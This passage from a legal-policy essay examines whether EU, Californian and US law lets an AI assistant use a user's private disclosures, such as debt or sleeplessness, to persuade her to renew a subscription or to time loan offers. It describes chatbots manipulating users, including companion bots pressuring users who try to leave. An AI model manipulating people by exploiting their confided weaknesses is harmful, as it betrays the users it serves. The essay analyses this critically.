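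They reject a system built on notice and choice because they think the notice is a fiction and companies can manufacture the choice. Behavioural research has documented predictable errors, such as a preference for leaving things as they are, and a company can design its products to exploit them. A subscription that renews unless Marta acts already benefits from that preference. They add a moral argument from the legal scholar James Penner, who thinks exploiting a weakness one was trusted to protect is worse than doing the same damage another way. Marta told the assistant about the debt to get help with it, so using that information to sell to her would be a betrayal as well as a sharp sales practice.

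#### Manipulation and hidden influence

Philosophers reach a similar limit by asking what harm manipulation does. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone's decisions covertly, by finding and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. They consider the damage to autonomy deeper than any financial loss, since the decision is no longer fully the person's own. Their longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), opens with a report that Facebook let advertisers target vulnerable teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" and "insecure". Timing a loan offer for when Marta sounds exhausted would work in much the same way.

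Klenk (2021) argues in *(Online) manipulation* that manipulation is only sometimes hidden but always careless, in that the influencer does not care whether the influence gives the other person good reasons. On that account, a company that picked a tone purely because it works could still manipulate Marta, even if it printed a notice that it chose the tone to encourage renewals. If manipulation had to be hidden, the company might escape the charge by printing that notice.

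#### Unequal memory

Dorri and Zwick add that when two people talk, both forget most of what they said, which makes it easier to forgive, change one's mind and start again. An assistant can keep the whole history while its user forgets. They call this imbalance memory power asymmetry. Unlike a buyer whose seller hides a product's faults, Marta knew every fact in her conversations at the time, but only the company can search all the conversations and combine those facts.

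They describe four ways this becomes power. The assistant can choose which past episodes to mention. It can control the account of what happened, as when a company cites archived chats in a subscription dispute and the customer has no comparable record. The user can come to depend on it to remember plans and promises, so that leaving means losing part of their own past. And over the years it can compile a record of the user's fears, temptations and shortages of money that the user could not produce. Marta might not notice that she agrees to purchases more readily after sleeping badly, but software that has recorded her sleep and her spending could find the pattern.

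The paper is theoretical, and its claims about consumers are propositions for others to test. It also doesn't by itself support a ban, because Dorri and Zwick believe that some memory does people good and that the harm grows when companies keep many years of history from many parts of life without clearly telling users. Their remedies include built-in forgetting, giving users access to their own records, and keeping each area of life separate through purpose limits and explicit consent. A supporter of outright prohibitions also has to argue from the profit motive that a company that earns money from Marta's weak moments should not be the one to ask for permission to use them.

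#### Digital rights groups and the charge of vagueness

Digital rights groups apply these ideas directly to chatbots. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (2026) sorts manipulative designs into five groups. One is "Data and Memory Exploitation", and others cover false emotional connection and coercive ways of charging money. According to Tech Policy Press' *When Users Say Goodbye to AI*, Michal Luria, who co-wrote the report, said on a podcast that such designs include any interaction that nudges users in a direction that puts the company's interest first, a description that would cover the reassuring reply to Marta.

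Companion apps, which offer users a simulated friend or partner, already use such designs. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reported research in which companion bots used at least one manipulative tactic in more than 37% of conversations where users said they were leaving. Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) includes the consumer group's draft of a state law to protect children from manipulative chatbots.

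Campaigners also distrust voluntary promises. In November 2024, when OpenAI still said it had no interest in putting ads in ChatGPT's conversations, Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) advised readers to be skeptical of the statement. It noted that Google's search results and Facebook had also begun without ads, and warned about what companies might do with stored chats. OpenAI began testing ads about fifteen months later.

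Opponents mainly object that nobody can say in advance what loyalty requires. *The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2022) reports that critics call such duties unnecessary, unworkable, too focused on individuals and hopelessly vague. A company might sincerely believe that the budgeting plan is good for Marta, and a regulator who overruled both the company and Marta would be deciding how she should spend her money. The best-interests rule could also permit more persuasion than she wants, since an assistant acting for her own good might keep bringing up cigarettes after she tells it to stop.

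Hartzog and Richards reply that narrower rules can supplement a broad duty. In *Legislating Data Loyalty* (2022), they propose separate duties for the areas where self-dealing is most tempting, including persuasion. Lawmakers could also presume that certain practices are disloyal unless the company shows otherwise, such as using a customer's money troubles to time a loan offer. This would make the duty easier to apply in clear cases, but the budgeting plan would be as hard to judge as before. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2024) still acknowledged some uncertainty about exactly what the duty should require, even as some American legislators were making it central to their privacy bills.

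### Rules about influence instead of purposes

The remaining position is that policing purposes is misplaced. A company writes its own statement of purposes, and it can choose wording as broad as OpenAI's "better user experience". If the company had told Marta at the start that it would use her chats to suggest products and services that might suit her, the loan offer could count as part of the original purpose rather than a new one.

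If the wording is too narrow, the company can ask for consent, which people will often give by clicking "I agree" out of habit. Zuiderveen Borgesius also draws on De Hert and Gutwirth, who describe data protection law as a "transparency tool". The right to privacy prohibits intruding into someone's life, with some exceptions, whereas data protection law allows a company to process data if it meets certain conditions. A company that states its purpose openly and keeps good records may satisfy many of those conditions while still influencing people in ways they would resent.

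Generative AI makes precise wording even harder. The law firm Cripps told the ICO that purpose limitation is extremely important to any data protection system, but that the twentieth-century way of applying it cannot work for generative models. These models respond to unpredictable requests, so a developer can hardly specify in advance how they will use personal data. If the developer describes the purpose in general terms instead, the rule becomes much weaker.

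A purpose limit also doesn't cover manipulation that uses none of the user's stored data. On this view, the law should judge the assistant by what it did to Marta. It would forbid false claims about cancelling, pressure on someone in distress and offers timed to catch people at their weakest, whether the assistant relied on a stored memory, a tremor in the user's voice or a lucky guess. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation fits this approach well because it is based on hidden influence and exploited weakness, regardless of why a company collected the data.

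Few people defend this position in full. Moerel and Prins come close, since they want to give up purpose limitation. But Biega and Finck cite them among critics who object that the principle obstructs useful work with data, not that it fails to stop manipulation. Zuiderveen Borgesius would keep the data rules and add others. He accepts some legal paternalism, as existing law does, but wants lawmakers to stop well short of protecting people from every bad choice. *When your AI knows you better than anyone*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, makes a related proposal that policymakers set clear standards for how organisations use people's conversations, since users can't be expected to study the fine print.

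Defenders of purpose limitation reply that harmful influence is much harder to prove than misuse of data. Each conversation is private and different, and a true, friendly reply looks the same whether the assistant wrote it to inform Marta or to keep her paying. An investigator who finds that the sales system read her notes on debt has concrete evidence. Purpose limits also take effect before anyone is harmed. Biega and Finck point out that companies can infer undisclosed facts, such as political convictions or personality traits, which makes the consequences hard to judge when the data is first collected.

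They also say purpose limitation is weak partly because of poor guidance and too little enforcement. A new law on influence would need both too, and regulators would have to develop them around a concept that researchers still dispute. That is a reason to doubt that such a law could replace purpose limitation soon, but it doesn't show that purpose limitation is enough.

### Where the positions part

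Five questions divide the positions:

- **Is persuading Marta a new purpose?** If it belongs to the help she asked for, the company needs no separate choice from her. If it doesn't, the company has to justify it separately.
- **Which legal ground could cover it, and can her agreement ever be insufficient?** Supporters of a separate choice rely on a valid yes or no. Supporters of a duty of loyalty would forbid some uses even after a yes.
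- **When does her voice sample count as biometric data?** The answer decides whether stricter data rules apply to it. A law about influence would treat a tired voice the same way in either case.
- **Does her own data make the assistant more persuasive?** The argument from unequal memory assumes that it does. If the data adds little, limits on its use would prevent less of the harm.
- **Can engineers build a purpose limit into the software, and can outsiders check it?** A separate choice protects Marta only if the assistant can use her debt for the budget and ignore it when she asks about her plan.

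## Whether making an assistant more persuasive is a new purpose

Persuasion is a method that a company can use for many purposes, from helping Marta stop smoking to keeping her on the paid plan. Whether a use complies with purpose limitation depends on the company's aim and on what it told Marta when it collected her data. If the stated purpose doesn't cover a use, the company must show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one, unless Marta consents or a specific law allows the use.

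### How specific a stated purpose must be

In 2013 the EU's national data protection authorities, which then met as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted an opinion on purpose limitation. They were interpreting the directive that the GDPR later replaced, but the GDPR kept the central wording almost unchanged. In their view, a purpose is specific enough if a reader can tell which kinds of processing it does and doesn't include. They listed four phrases that usually aren't specific enough without more detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research".

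"Personalize your experience" is very close to the first of these. A reader can't tell from it whether the company may do more than shorten Marta's answers. The authorities also wanted purposes to be explicit, meaning that the company's staff, regulators and users should all understand them the same way.

OpenAI's European policy does better because it gives examples of personalization, but they all serve the user. Someone who read them would expect shorter answers and would learn nothing about renewals, so the examples make it harder to classify the reassuring reply as personalization.

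How much detail a company must give about its purpose depends on what it does. The authorities contrasted a boutique that posts a catalogue to 200 customers with a large retailer that sells across Europe and uses complex analytics to target its offers. The boutique can describe its purpose in a sentence, but the retailer has to explain how it processes the data and disclose the criteria it uses to profile customers. A company that infers people's worries from their private conversations resembles the retailer. By that standard, "we use your chats to promote our services" would not cover the reassuring reply, because Marta would not know that the company chooses a tone to suit what it has learned about her.

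The notice doesn't have to be long. The authorities warned that overly legalistic detail can make it less useful, and recommended a short statement with more information available to readers who want it. A company may also group related uses under one broad heading, provided it describes each purpose and doesn't use the heading to justify a use that is only remotely connected.

Biega and her co-authors (2023) interviewed 23 European users about six common purposes, including "Personalized Content" and "Personalized Advertising", and found that most descriptions of them lacked the information people wanted. The study concerned privacy notices in general, and 23 interviews are too few to show how widespread the problem is. A vague purpose also makes the rest of the legal analysis harder. Becker's *Purpose definition as a crucial step for determining the legal basis* treats defining the purpose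 as a step a company must take before it can identify its legal ground.

### What the Court of Justice decided in Digi

The EU judgment most directly about reuse is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), usually called *Digi*. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server failure in April 2018. To run tests and correct errors, it copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a new database, which it forgot to delete. In September 2019 an ethical hacker told the company that he had accessed data on about 322,000 people. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forints, about €248,000, and Digi challenged the authority's decision in court.

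The Court held that "further processing" means anything a company does with personal data after collecting it, whatever the reason. Copying Marta's remark about her debt from the chat log into the assistant's memory is therefore further processing. But compatibility matters only if the later step has a different purpose from the original one. If the assistant stores the remark to help with next month's budget, the purpose is the same.

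For purposes that differ, the Court asked whether there was "a specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between them and whether the new use departed from what customers could legitimately expect. It found such a link in Digi's case, because errors in the customer database could disrupt the service that customers had paid for. Nothing in the case file suggested that the data was sensitive or that the testing had harmed anyone. The Court left the final assessment to the Hungarian judges. In March 2023, the Court repeated the test in almost the same words in Norra Stockholm Bygg, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in *Change of Purpose (Article 6(4) GDPR)*.

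Digi fared worse under a separate rule limiting how long companies may keep data. Even if Digi made the copy lawfully, the company could not keep it after finishing the tests, and it made no difference that it had done so by oversight. A company that copies Marta's chats to fix a fault in its assistant would likewise have to delete the copy once it had fixed the fault, so a sales team could not use it later.

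### The five factors applied to Marta

Article 6(4) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* lists five factors that a company must consider, along with anything else relevant: the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for the person, and the safeguards. Suppose Marta's assistant collected her data to answer her questions and personalize the answers, and she has not consented to anything further. Neither Digi nor the 2013 opinion dealt with an AI assistant, so the results in the table are inferred from those sources and are not settled law.

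| Factor | Shorter answers | Reassuring reply to keep her subscribed | Loan offer tailored to her worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Same purpose | Weak: same service, different aim | Very weak: same subject, another company's product |
| Context of collection | She expects it | She expects a fair answer about the plan | She mentioned the debt to get help with it |
| Nature of the data | A minor preference | Private conversations, including her debt | Debt, plus sleep problems that may be health data |
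| Consequences | Slight | A recurring cost she may not be able to afford | Possibly more debt |
| Safeguards | Few needed | A separate choice, or a reply that doesn't use her worries | Explicit permission, or an ad that doesn't use her worries |
| Result | No new purpose | Probably incompatible | Almost certainly incompatible |

#### The link between the purposes

The company's best argument for the reassuring reply is that keeping Marta subscribed supports the service, because she can get help with her budget only while she has a subscription. But that argument would justify anything a company did to stop a customer leaving. Correcting the errors in Digi made the service work, whereas persuading Marta to renew doesn't improve her budget advice.

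A closer comparison in the 2013 opinion is a shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables and wants to use a customer's email address and purchase history to send personalized offers for its dairy products. The authorities did not rule this out, but said the shop could not assume that the use was compatible. EU rules on electronic marketing let a business email its own customers about similar products if they can easily opt out. The authorities distinguished such ordinary mailings from those based on sensitive data or more intrusive profiling. By analogy, the company could probably tell Marta what the paid plan includes, but choosing a tone to suit her private worries is closer to the profiling that concerned the authorities.

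The closest example to the loan offer is a doctor who gives his wife, a travel agent, the names of patients just out of hospital so that she can sell them recuperative holidays. The authorities thought this use was likely to be incompatible, even though the holiday and the treatment both relate to recovery. The comparison is imperfect because a doctor owes patients professional secrecy and this one gave medical data to someone else, whereas Marta's company could choose the ad itself without sharing her data. But the example still shows that two uses of data can have different purposes even when they concern the same subject.

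#### Context and expectations

The context factor concerns what a reasonable person in Marta's position would expect, given her relationship with the company. The authorities noted that some services, such as email, diaries and note-taking tools, create an expectation of stricter confidentiality. An assistant that people tell about their debts and sleepless nights is much like a diary. The authorities also considered the balance of power, including how easily a customer could leave, and Marta would lose the assistant's memory of her if she switched.

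A company could reply that nobody expects an assistant to be strictly neutral about its owner's products. Marta might well expect a favorable description of the plan, as she would from a shop assistant, but that doesn't mean she would expect the assistant to draw on what she told it about money at two in the morning.

#### The nature of the data

Debt isn't special category data, but Article 6(4) requires companies to consider the nature of the data in general, and mentions the special categories only as a particular concern. The authorities thought that communications and location data could also need extra care, and they considered inferences too. In one of their examples, a department store analyses ordinary purchases to predict which customers are pregnant, and a father learns of his teenage daughter's pregnancy from the advertisements that arrive at home. The problem was mainly what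 the store inferred from the purchases. An assistant that combines Marta's late-night messages with her budget to judge when she is anxious would be doing something similar, even if each piece of data looks harmless by itself.

#### The consequences

Companies have to weigh good effects as well as bad ones. A cheap loan that replaced an expensive one could help Marta, and the paid plan's budgeting tools might save her more than they cost. But the authorities thought that the more negative or uncertain a use's effects were, the less likely the use was to be compatible. They also counted distress as a negative effect, such as the shock of learning that one has lost control of private information. Marta might feel this if she found out why the loan offer appeared, even if she never took the loan.

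Using personal data to help people may still be incompatible with the purpose for which it was collected. The opinion describes a supermarket that joins a public health campaign, searches its loyalty card records for people who buy a lot of alcohol or fatty food, and sends them leaflets with health advice. Some customers might welcome the leaflets and others might feel singled out, and the authorities saw serious compatibility problems. By the same reasoning, an assistant that started nudging Marta toward healthier habits without being asked could also be subject to the compatibility test, even though nobody would profit.

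#### Safeguards

The GDPR gives encryption and pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes) as examples of safeguards. Both protect Marta from outsiders who might read her data, but they do little against persuasion, because the company intends the message to reach her in particular. For research and statistics, the authorities recommended functional separation, which ensures that nobody can use the data to make decisions about individuals. Persuasive personalization can't meet that condition, because it uses the data to decide what to say to an individual.

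The remaining factors are openness and choice, and an example in the opinion shows how much they can matter. A gardening chain offers its loyalty card with or without personalized discounts, explains how it analyses purchases, and lets customers see their own records. A customer who chose the discounts receives an offer for a new lawnmower just as her old one starts to fail. The chain used her data to time the offer, but the authorities found this much less troubling than the pregnancy predictions, because she had chosen the discounts and could have predicted the offer. So timing an offer to a person's needs is not incompatible in itself.

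The authorities also said, more generally, that a company that wants to predict an individual customer's preferences or behaviour and act on the prediction will almost always need that person's opt-in consent. They included profiling for direct marketing and behavioural advertising. This is the strongest support for the last two results in the table. Under Article 6(4), a new use based on valid consent does not have to pass the compatibility test.

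It is settled that a company whose new purpose rests on neither consent nor a specific law must consider these factors, and that it needs a close link between the purposes. A court could still find that keeping a customer subscribed is more than weakly linked to serving her, or give less weight to information about debt because the GDPR doesn't list it as sensitive. Since the company must be able to show that it complies, unresolved doubt should count against it.

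### The duty to tell users first

Under Article 13(3) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a company that plans to use a person's data for another purpose must tell them the new purpose before it starts. It must also give relevant details, such as how long it will keep the data and what rights the person has, including any right to object. Article 14(4) sets the same duty for data the company obtained from someone else, which could include an advertiser's record of Marta's purchases.

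The duty applies even when the new purpose is compatible. If a court decided that the reassuring reply passed the compatibility test, the company would still have to tell Marta before it used her conversations to encourage renewals. An email announcing "changes to our privacy policy" would not be enough unless it stated the new purpose.

The GDPR doesn't set a notice period. In 2018 guidelines, the same authorities advised companies to leave a reasonable gap between the notice and the new use, and a longer one if the use is intrusive or unexpected. They also recommended that companies explain why they consider the purposes compatible. OpenAI emailed European users about ads little more than a week before the ads began to appear. That left little time for a user who wanted to review years of chats before deciding what to delete.

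Notice can't make an incompatible use compatible. The 2013 opinion describes a photo-sharing site that promises to share users' pictures only "with whom you want, when you want". Two years later, the site emails users that it will use their pictures for any purpose, including its own promotion, unless they remove the pictures within 30 days. Users also have to click "I accept" to keep using the site. The authorities thought consent obtained this way was unlikely to make up for such an unexpected change.

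### Recent guidance on generative AI

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions handle personal data. Those institutions follow a separate regulation, the EUDPR, whose rules on purposes closely match the GDPR's. The EDPS's *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025) therefore doesn't bind OpenAI or Google, but it shows how a European regulator applies purpose limitation to generative AI.

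The EDPS wants a specific purpose for each stage of a system's life, from training and fine-tuning to everyday use. In its example of a language model used in recruitment, training the model on public text to handle language in general is one purpose, adapting it with old recruitment records to screen CVs is another, and helping staff run interviews is a third. Before reusing data from one stage for something else, an institution has to check that the purposes are compatible.

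For Marta, this matters most if the company uses her chats to train a reward model that scores replies by how well they persuade. The company collected the chats to answer her questions, and that purpose would not cover reusing them to develop a different capability. A general purpose of "improving our models" would not obviously tell her that the improvement meant getting more people to renew.

The EDPS accepts that developers of general-purpose systems find it harder to define a purpose before they know every application. It still expects them to describe the type of model, its intended functions and the uses they can foresee. It cites the 2013 opinion for this requirement, and that citation suggests that generative AI hasn't changed the authorities' approach. A company that designs a system to increase renewals can easily foresee that use.

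The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, is preparing guidance under its data protection treaty, Convention 108, and the modernised version, Convention 108+. Its *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (12 May 2026) treats purpose limitation as one of the treaty principles that are harder to uphold in systems built on language models. One reason is that people may be unable to find out whether, how and for what purposes a system has processed their data. The draft also raises the "extensive use of personal data" to support systems that adapt to people and act on their behalf.

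The draft's advice on risk assessments is relevant to the compatibility test. The Council of Europe committee that wrote it states that an assessment may show that a design choice or a use of data is incompatible with the treaty. Extra safeguards may then not be enough, and the organisation should redesign the system or abandon the use. The committee rejects treating an assessment as a form to complete before going ahead, as companies sometimes do. It also asks organisations to examine risks in both the model and the system around it. A company therefore couldn't clear its assistant by testing the language model alone, because the instruction to keep Marta subscribed might be in a prompt and the record of her debt in a separate memory store. The text was still a draft in May, and the committee describes it as a supplement to the treaty that doesn't change anyone's obligations.

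### California's expectations rule

California has the nearest American equivalent to the compatibility test, in force since 2023 as section 7002 of the regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Businesses covered by the act may collect and use personal information only as far as is reasonably necessary and proportionate for the original purpose, or for another purpose that they have disclosed and that fits the context in which they collected the information. The original purpose must match what consumers reasonably expect.

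Those expectations depend on the consumer's relationship with the business, the type and amount of information, where it came from and how the business collected it, how clearly the business explained its purpose, and how obvious it was that other companies were involved. In one of the regulation's examples, a person who provides a fingerprint to unlock a phone likely expects the business to use it only for that. Marta recorded her voice so that the assistant could recognise her. She would have a similar argument, independent of any biometric privacy statute, if the company analysed the recording for signs of anxiety.

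To decide whether a further purpose fits the context, a business considers how strongly the new purpose is linked to what consumers expected when their data was collected. The link is strong when the business uses the data to fix faults in a service the consumer requested, and the EU court reached the same conclusion in Digi. Using files from a cloud storage service to develop unrelated facial recognition has a weak link. If the new purpose fails this test, the business needs the consumer's consent.

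Shorter answers would easily pass under California's rule. The reassuring reply is harder to judge than under the GDPR, because the business also considers whether the new purpose is on the act's list of recognised business purposes, which includes some advertising and marketing. The company could cite that list to justify promoting its plan to Marta, but it would still have to show that it needed the information about her debt to do so, and that the use was proportionate to the possible harm. The loan offer is harder to justify on nearly every point, since Marta had no reason to expect a lender to be involved. As with the GDPR, these conclusions are arguments from the wording of the rule.

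### The Federal Trade Commission and changed terms

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and it has long objected to companies loosening their promises about data they already hold. In 2004 it settled a case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to share customers' information with other businesses without consent, but it began renting the information out and later rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. The settlement required Gateway to get people's express consent before making such a change again.

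The Commission made a similar claim against Facebook in a case announced in 2011, alleging that changes in 2009 had made information public that users had chosen to keep private. In 2023 it alleged that Vitagene, a genetic testing company, had expanded the range of businesses it might share customers' data with and had not properly told people who had already supplied theirs. FTC staff applied this position to AI in February 2024, warning that a company could break the law if it adopted more permissive data practices, such as using people's data to train AI, and disclosed this only by quietly amending its terms.

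These cases ended in settlements, and a staff warning isn't binding, so they are better evidence of what the FTC will pursue than of what a court would decide. They also protect a narrower interest than the European test does, because the FTC compares the new practice with the company's earlier promise, while an EU regulator compares it with the purpose of collection and with what the person could expect. If Marta lived in Ohio and her assistant's provider had promised to use her chats only to answer her questions, using them to sell her a loan would resemble the Gateway case. Without that promise, the FTC would need a different argument.

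### Declaring a broad purpose at the start

A company might try to avoid the compatibility test by saying from the start that it will use conversations "to personalize your experience and offer products and services that may interest you".

In Europe this is unlikely to work as written, because a purpose that vague fails the requirement to be specific. The 2013 opinion considers a bank whose standard terms mention informing clients about other services they may be interested in, and finds the phrase too general to be useful. Being vague doesn't give a company more freedom either. In the authorities' view, a regulator who finds the stated purpose unclear should reconstruct the real one from the facts and from what people could reasonably have understood. For Marta, that would be help with her questions. The authorities also rejected comparing only the wording of the old and new purposes, because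 that would encourage companies to draft ever broader ones.

Digi argued that its test database served the broader purpose of keeping customers' data accessible, which would have made the purpose the same as the original one. The Court of Justice of the European Union instead assessed the use as testing and error correction, because the Hungarian court had described the facts that way. The judgment therefore doesn't establish a general rule against companies choosing convenient descriptions of their purposes, but it does show that a court can examine the actual use and doesn't have to accept the company's description.

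The objection is stronger when a company states its purpose precisely. Suppose it told new users, "We use what you tell us about money and health to choose the tone most likely to keep you subscribed." That statement is specific and explicit, so persuasion would be part of the original purpose for anything users said afterwards, and the compatibility test would not stop it. The company would still need a legal ground and a legitimate purpose, which the authorities took to mean one consistent with the law as a whole, including consumer protection law. It could apply the new statement to conversations it had collected earlier only if it met the rules on further use. It would also have to show that statement to people deciding whether to confide in its assistant, and some of them would confide less or go elsewhere.

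Precise wording also helps a business in California, because the clarity of its disclosures affects what consumers can reasonably expect. But disclosure is only one of the five considerations, so a notice would not automatically outweigh the fact that Marta came for help with a budget. A broad policy helps most against the FTC's objection to changed terms. If a company had reserved from the start the right to use chats for sales, it would not have changed its terms, and the Commission would have to show that the original wording was deceptive or that the practice itself was unfair.

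## Which legal ground could cover persuasive use, and what is forbidden on any ground

Even a precisely stated purpose needs one of the GDPR's six legal grounds. Three hardly matter for an assistant that tries to keep Marta subscribed, because no law obliges the company to do so, nobody's life depends on it, and selling subscriptions isn't a public task. The company would have to rely on its contract with her, its own legitimate interests or her consent. It needs a ground for each purpose, so the one that covers help with her budget doesn't automatically cover a sales pitch.

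### Contract

The fullest judicial account of these grounds is Meta v Bundeskartellamt, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union answered questions from German judges in July 2023. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had objected in February 2019 to the way Meta combined data from Facebook with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps.

A company can rely on a contract only if using the data is "objectively indispensable" to something the contract promises the user. It must show that it could not deliver the main thing the user signed up for without that use, and that no workable, less intrusive alternative exists. Mentioning the use in the contract makes no difference, and usefulness isn't enough. The Court doubted that personalized content met this test, because Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it, even though users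 may like a feed that matches their interests. It left the final assessment to the German court.

In January 2025 the Court applied the test to a much smaller kind of personalization. The French railway company SNCF made online customers choose between "Monsieur" and "Madame" so it could address them by title. The Court held that this wasn't indispensable to selling train tickets, because a polite greeting can leave the title out. A tone chosen to suit Marta's worries about money is even less essential to the service she pays for.

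In the National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary for the performance or conclusion*, practitioners objected to the Court's reasoning about Facebook, asking what is indispensable to a social network if personalization isn't. The objection is stronger for some assistants than it was for Facebook. For example, an assistant that coaches Marta to quit smoking would do it poorly if it couldn't remember her last relapse. The Court left room for this argument by saying that each separable service should be assessed on its own. If Marta signs up for coaching, the company can argue that remembering her relapses, and using them to persuade her not to smoke, is part of the service she ordered.

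A general assistant is a harder case. OpenAI bases personalization partly on its contract with the user, but ChatGPT still answers questions with memory switched off, which suggests that memory isn't indispensable to the basic service. The company could reply that memory is a separate service for those who switch it on. The contract would then cover remembering that Marta likes short answers, but not using what it knows about her debt to sell her a renewal, since she can have memory and answers without the sales pitch.

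The contract ground also covers steps that a person requests before entering a contract. Marta asked whether she should keep her plan, so the company may look up what she pays and when the plan renews, but she didn't ask it to find the tone most likely to stop her leaving.

### Legitimate interests

A company can rely on legitimate interests without asking the user first, but the Court set three conditions. The company must have a legitimate interest and tell people what it is when it collects their data. It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method could reasonably achieve the same thing as effectively. The person's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's.

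Keeping customers can be a legitimate interest. In October 2024, the Court confirmed that a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that passed members' details to sponsors for payment. The GDPR's preamble mentions direct marketing as a possible example.

Whether the company needs Marta's data depends on how it describes its aim. It doesn't need her conversations to tell her what the paid plan includes. If it wants as many renewals as possible, it can argue that a message fitted to her worries would work better than a general one. That argument fails if tailoring hardly helps, but the better tailoring works on someone anxious about money, the more her interests weigh against the company in the next step.

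The balancing step depends heavily on what users can reasonably expect. The law firm Clifford Chance (2023) read Meta v Bundeskartellamt as ruling out legitimate interest as a ground for advertising profiles where the scale and intrusiveness of the processing exceed those expectations. Meta had pointed out that advertising pays for Facebook, but SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, reported that the Court did not accept this as justifying personalized advertising as a legitimate interest.

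A company that runs an assistant could argue that its case differs from Meta's. Meta gathered data from all over the web, including from sites where people had no idea that Facebook was present, whereas Marta typed her remark directly into the service that would use it. The Court was considering that wider kind of collection, and it left the balancing to national judges. But Marta treats the assistant rather like a diary, so the material is more private than what Meta gathered, and the use is harder to see because the reply gives no sign that it draws on her worries to sell her something.

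Even where the balance favours the company, Marta can stop it from using her data for direct marketing. Article 21 of the GDPR gives everyone an absolute right to object to this use, including profiling for that purpose, so the company can't refuse by arguing that its interests are stronger. If the reassuring reply counts as marketing, as it should when the company designs it to sell a renewal, the company must stop using her data this way once she objects.

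Legitimate interests could therefore support shorter answers, and probably an ordinary reminder of what the plan offers. That ground is weak for the reassuring reply and weaker for the loan offer.

### Consent

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. A box the company ticked in advance doesn't count. The company must be able to prove that the user consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. For special category data under Article 9, such as health information, consent must also be explicit.

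For the reassuring reply, a valid request for consent might read: "May we use what you have told us about money to encourage you to keep your paid plan?" A question about "a more personal experience" would not tell Marta what she was agreeing to. One yes would not cover both the renewal and a lender's advertisement, because those are different purposes. If she later withdrew her consent, the company would have to stop, but the withdrawal would not make the earlier use unlawful. It would therefore give her little help against a model the company had already trained on her conversations.

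#### When refusing must cost nothing

Consent isn't freely given if the consequences of refusing it are too serious. In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, according to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), the court held that people can validly consent to processing by a company that dominates its market. But dominance is an important factor in deciding whether they chose freely, and the company has to prove that they did.

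In its reasoning, the Court added that users must be able to refuse uses of their data that aren't necessary for the contract without giving up the service entirely. The company must offer them an equivalent alternative, if necessary for an appropriate fee. Companies took the words "appropriate fee" as permission to charge people who refuse, and Meta introduced a paid, ad-free version of Facebook and Instagram in Europe a few months later.

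The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in an April 2024 opinion that large platforms would in most cases fail to obtain valid consent if they offered only a choice between behavioural advertising and a fee. It advised them to consider a third, free option with advertising that uses little or no personal data. A fee must also not be so high that people effectively have no choice.

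By this standard, OpenAI's arrangement for ads in ChatGPT is easier to defend than Meta's first one. Free users can refuse personalized ads without paying or losing features, and only those who want no ads at all must pay more or accept a reduced service. That choice would matter much more if a court held that generic ads need consent too, since it isn't obvious that an assistant with fewer messages and no image generation is equivalent to the ordinary one.

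Marta already pays for her plan, so the company can't say it needs persuasive replies to fund a free service. A fair alternative for her would be the same plan at the same price, with an assistant that answers questions about renewal without using her worries.

### Limits on combining data for advertising

Consent doesn't let a company use all the personal data it holds for as long as it likes. In Schrems v Meta, decided in October 2024, the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems complained that Facebook showed him advertising aimed at gay people. *CJEU*, published by his organisation noyb, reports that one question before the Court was whether a platform may pool all the personal data it has for targeted advertising "without restriction as to time or type of data".

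In its ruling, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Court held that the principle of data minimisation prevents a company from combining and analysing everything it has obtained, on or off its platform, in this way. Meta responded that it takes privacy very seriously and doesn't use special category data to personalize ads, according to the BBC's *Meta must limit data for personalised ads*.

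This matters for assistants because their records can cover many years and nearly every part of a person's life. Data minimisation applies whichever legal ground a company uses. Even if Marta agreed to personalized ads this year, the company would have to limit how far back it looked and which kinds of conversation it used. The Court did not set a time limit or list the permitted kinds, so companies have some freedom to set these limits.

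The principle's weakness is that it measures necessity against the company's purpose. A company whose purpose is to persuade as effectively as possible can claim that every additional detail is relevant. Schrems v Meta rules out the extreme version of that claim for advertising. No judgment has yet applied the principle to persuasion in an assistant's replies, though it isn't confined to ads.

The Court also ruled that Schrems's public statements about his sexuality did not amount to consent for Meta to collect other data about it from outside websites and apps and use it for advertising, as 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains. By the same logic, a public post by Marta about her insomnia would not entitle the company to use what she told her assistant about it.

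### The Cologne ruling on Snapchat's chatbot

A German court has applied these rules to conversations with an AI assistant. Snapchat, a messaging app open to anyone aged 13 or over, includes a chatbot called My AI that runs on ChatGPT. Before first using it, people had to confirm a notice stating, among other things, that My AI could use the information they provided to improve Snap's products and personalize their experience, including ads.

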